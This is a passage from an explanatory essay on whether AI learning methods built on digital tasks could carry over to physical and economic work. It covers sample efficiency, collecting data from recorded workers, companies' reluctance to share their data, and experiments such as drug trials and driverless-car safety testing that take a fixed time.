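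- **New paradigms** could come from a massive parallel search if current methods hit a limit.

Sceptics reply that a learner designed on digital tasks may not work on messy real-world ones, since a network trained on one task often does badly on another. Davidson answers that this confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either. His other examples are the transformer and human learning. The table adds what each needed to learn in the new setting.

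| Learning method | Where it began | Where it also worked | Data it needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Board games | Other board games | 21 million to 44 million games each |
| Transformer | Text | Images, audio, robot control | Large new data sets |
| Human learning | Life as hunters on the savannah | Mathematics, medicine, office work | Hours to years of experience |

The examples show that a learning method can carry over to new domains, but only the human example shows a method that also stays sample-efficient, as Davidson's argument requires. The transformer works for controlling robots, but it has not learned to do so from a few hours of practice.

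Human learning also transferred in the opposite direction from the one Davidson needs. Evolution shaped it through physical and social life, and it turned out to work on abstract problems, whereas Davidson needs a method developed on abstract problems to work on physical ones. Patel's essay gives Davidson some support, though. Patel notes that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store the weights of a leading model, so evolution probably passed on a way of learning and not much detailed knowledge. That suggests a compact, general method exists, but it doesn't show that researchers could find it using digital tasks.

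Davidson also argues that companies would have an advantage over evolution, which never selected human learning for office work. A company could develop a learning method on coding and maths, then test whether it also worked for learning to play *World of Warcraft*, use specialised accounting software, or operate a confusing government IT system. If it did, the remaining step to physical work would be smaller. The company could also use a few real tasks as checks.

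Robotics would be a good test of a learning method because an AI company could do it in its own laboratory. If people can learn to operate a robot arm within hours, a method as efficient as a person should take about as long. Testing whether the method can learn to run a business would be harder, because useful feedback may take years. Reed's objection that researchers can't compare learning methods without real problems therefore seems strongest for jobs with slow feedback.

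Narayanan and Kapoor question whether there is a single method to find. They point out that in-context learning is already sample-efficient, but only on a limited set of tasks. They also warn about flawed tests, using the example of a sepsis prediction tool built by Epic, a maker of hospital software. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer. Epic's tool was a trained model, not a learning method, but a company would also depend on tests to choose between learning methods, and a flawed test could lead it to choose the wrong one.

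### How well does reinforcement learning transfer?

Davidson himself says that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel also cites Toby Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's early reasoning models, that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

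*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, by Mechanize, is more hopeful. Mechanize expects models to generalise broadly once they have had tens of thousands of years of task experience, and proposes to supply this by having AI recreate existing software. The company has a commercial interest in this forecast. It concedes that writing good tests takes substantial engineering effort and that programmers rarely copy software exactly.

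Small experiments have found some transfer between digital subjects. Absolute Zero's practice on programming puzzles also improved its maths, and what the self-play pretraining system of Cowsik and colleagues learned from program output carried over to text, images and DNA. Neither experiment tested physical work.

Even within programming, test results can overstate what a model has learned. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, observed that AI did better than most engineers on narrow coding tasks but still needed close supervision. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that passed the automatic grading in SWE-bench, a test based on real programming problems. AI has taken over more engineering work since 2025, but companies have also trained it on many more kinds of task, so this does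 not establish how well its skills transfer.

Davidson distinguishes trained networks from learning algorithms, and all of this evidence concerns the former and is weak evidence about the latter. That objection is fair for three of his four routes, but not for in-context learning, where, as he notes, the weights themselves would do the learning. Whether that skill extended from digital to physical tasks would depend on how well a trained network generalises, which is a known weakness of such networks. The weakness also matters during the loop, because the AI that has to discover the new algorithm would itself be a trained network working on an unfamiliar problem.

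### Four months of recordings

Davidson thinks the data could be collected quickly if the new learner learned as well as people do. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience.

The arithmetic works if one year means a working year, since 1,000 people times a third of a year is 333 years, or about 670,000 hours. If a person needs five years to master the job, the recordings hold over 60 times that much experience, so the AI could learn considerably less efficiently than people and still have enough. But at the efficiency of today's self-driving systems, the recordings would be far too small. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so Patel's comparison implies that self-driving systems needed at least 93 million hours of data, 140 times as much as the recordings would provide.

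Recordings also show only what people did, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so a model learning from them might still have to practise. Patel compares teaching current models to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, then writing notes for the next student. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could come closer to the way people learn, who notice what went well or badly and adjust. He says current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from each adjustment.

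Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share their records. He considers refusal the default today, when the best sales pitch to a business is a promise never to train on its data. He expects most companies to give in, because AI could create enough value that they could be paid more than their expected profits. Companies could also let a model train on their data for their use alone, although the model would learn more slowly than if they pooled it.

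In a footnote, Davidson shows how the bargaining could still fail despite a large total gain. Suppose three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third company takes $4 because its data is scarce. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, instead of the $2 they earned before. If all three sell, at least one receives $3 or less and would earn more by refusing to sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this example is.

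He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. Once one company had adopted it, rivals would find it hard to avoid doing the same. He expects slower learning in jobs with skills specific to one role, where an AI might have to shadow the only person who has them, and possibly real delays in heavily regulated industries.

Patel expects work in the economy to become the main source of AI improvement. AI copies would do different jobs and combine what they learned. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen even without a software one. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less. In December 2025, he estimated that human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away.

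Erdil and Barnett similarly expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs before it takes over most scientific research. They listed 14 tasks done by medical scientists and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone. Many of the other tasks involve handling tissue samples or toxic materials. This is weak evidence about AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers, but it shows why a system that had mastered AI research would still be far from able to replace a medical scientist. Erdil and Besiroglu later founded Mechanize, betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour.

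### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some knowledge would take just as long to obtain no matter how well an AI learned. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree on this, and gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor add drug testing and economic policy, where experiments affect people, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale them up quickly.

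Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI makes the design work a thousand times as fast, the whole project still takes about eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast as before. Better judgement could keep more useless drugs out of trials, and companies could test many drugs at once. Researchers could also measure an early sign in the blood instead of a slow outcome such as death. But they would first have to show that the sign predicts the outcome, and that study would take as long as measuring the outcome itself.

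Showing that a system is safe can have a similar minimum. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need three years. Less serious crashes happen more often and could provide earlier evidence, but a better learning algorithm would not reduce the miles needed to show that the fatal crash rate was as low.

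Physical capacity also limits how many experiments can run. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the main obstacle to better medicine is an economy too small to support the necessary infrastructure. According to Stewart's summary of a related essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho say that predictions of rapid nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard these technologies are to build.

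None of these experiments is part of the software loop, so they would not slow AI's progress at AI research. Most of what Davidson's one-year estimate covers does not need them either, because an AI can learn an existing job from recordings of people doing it. An AI could not learn which drug slows ageing this way, because nobody knows yet.
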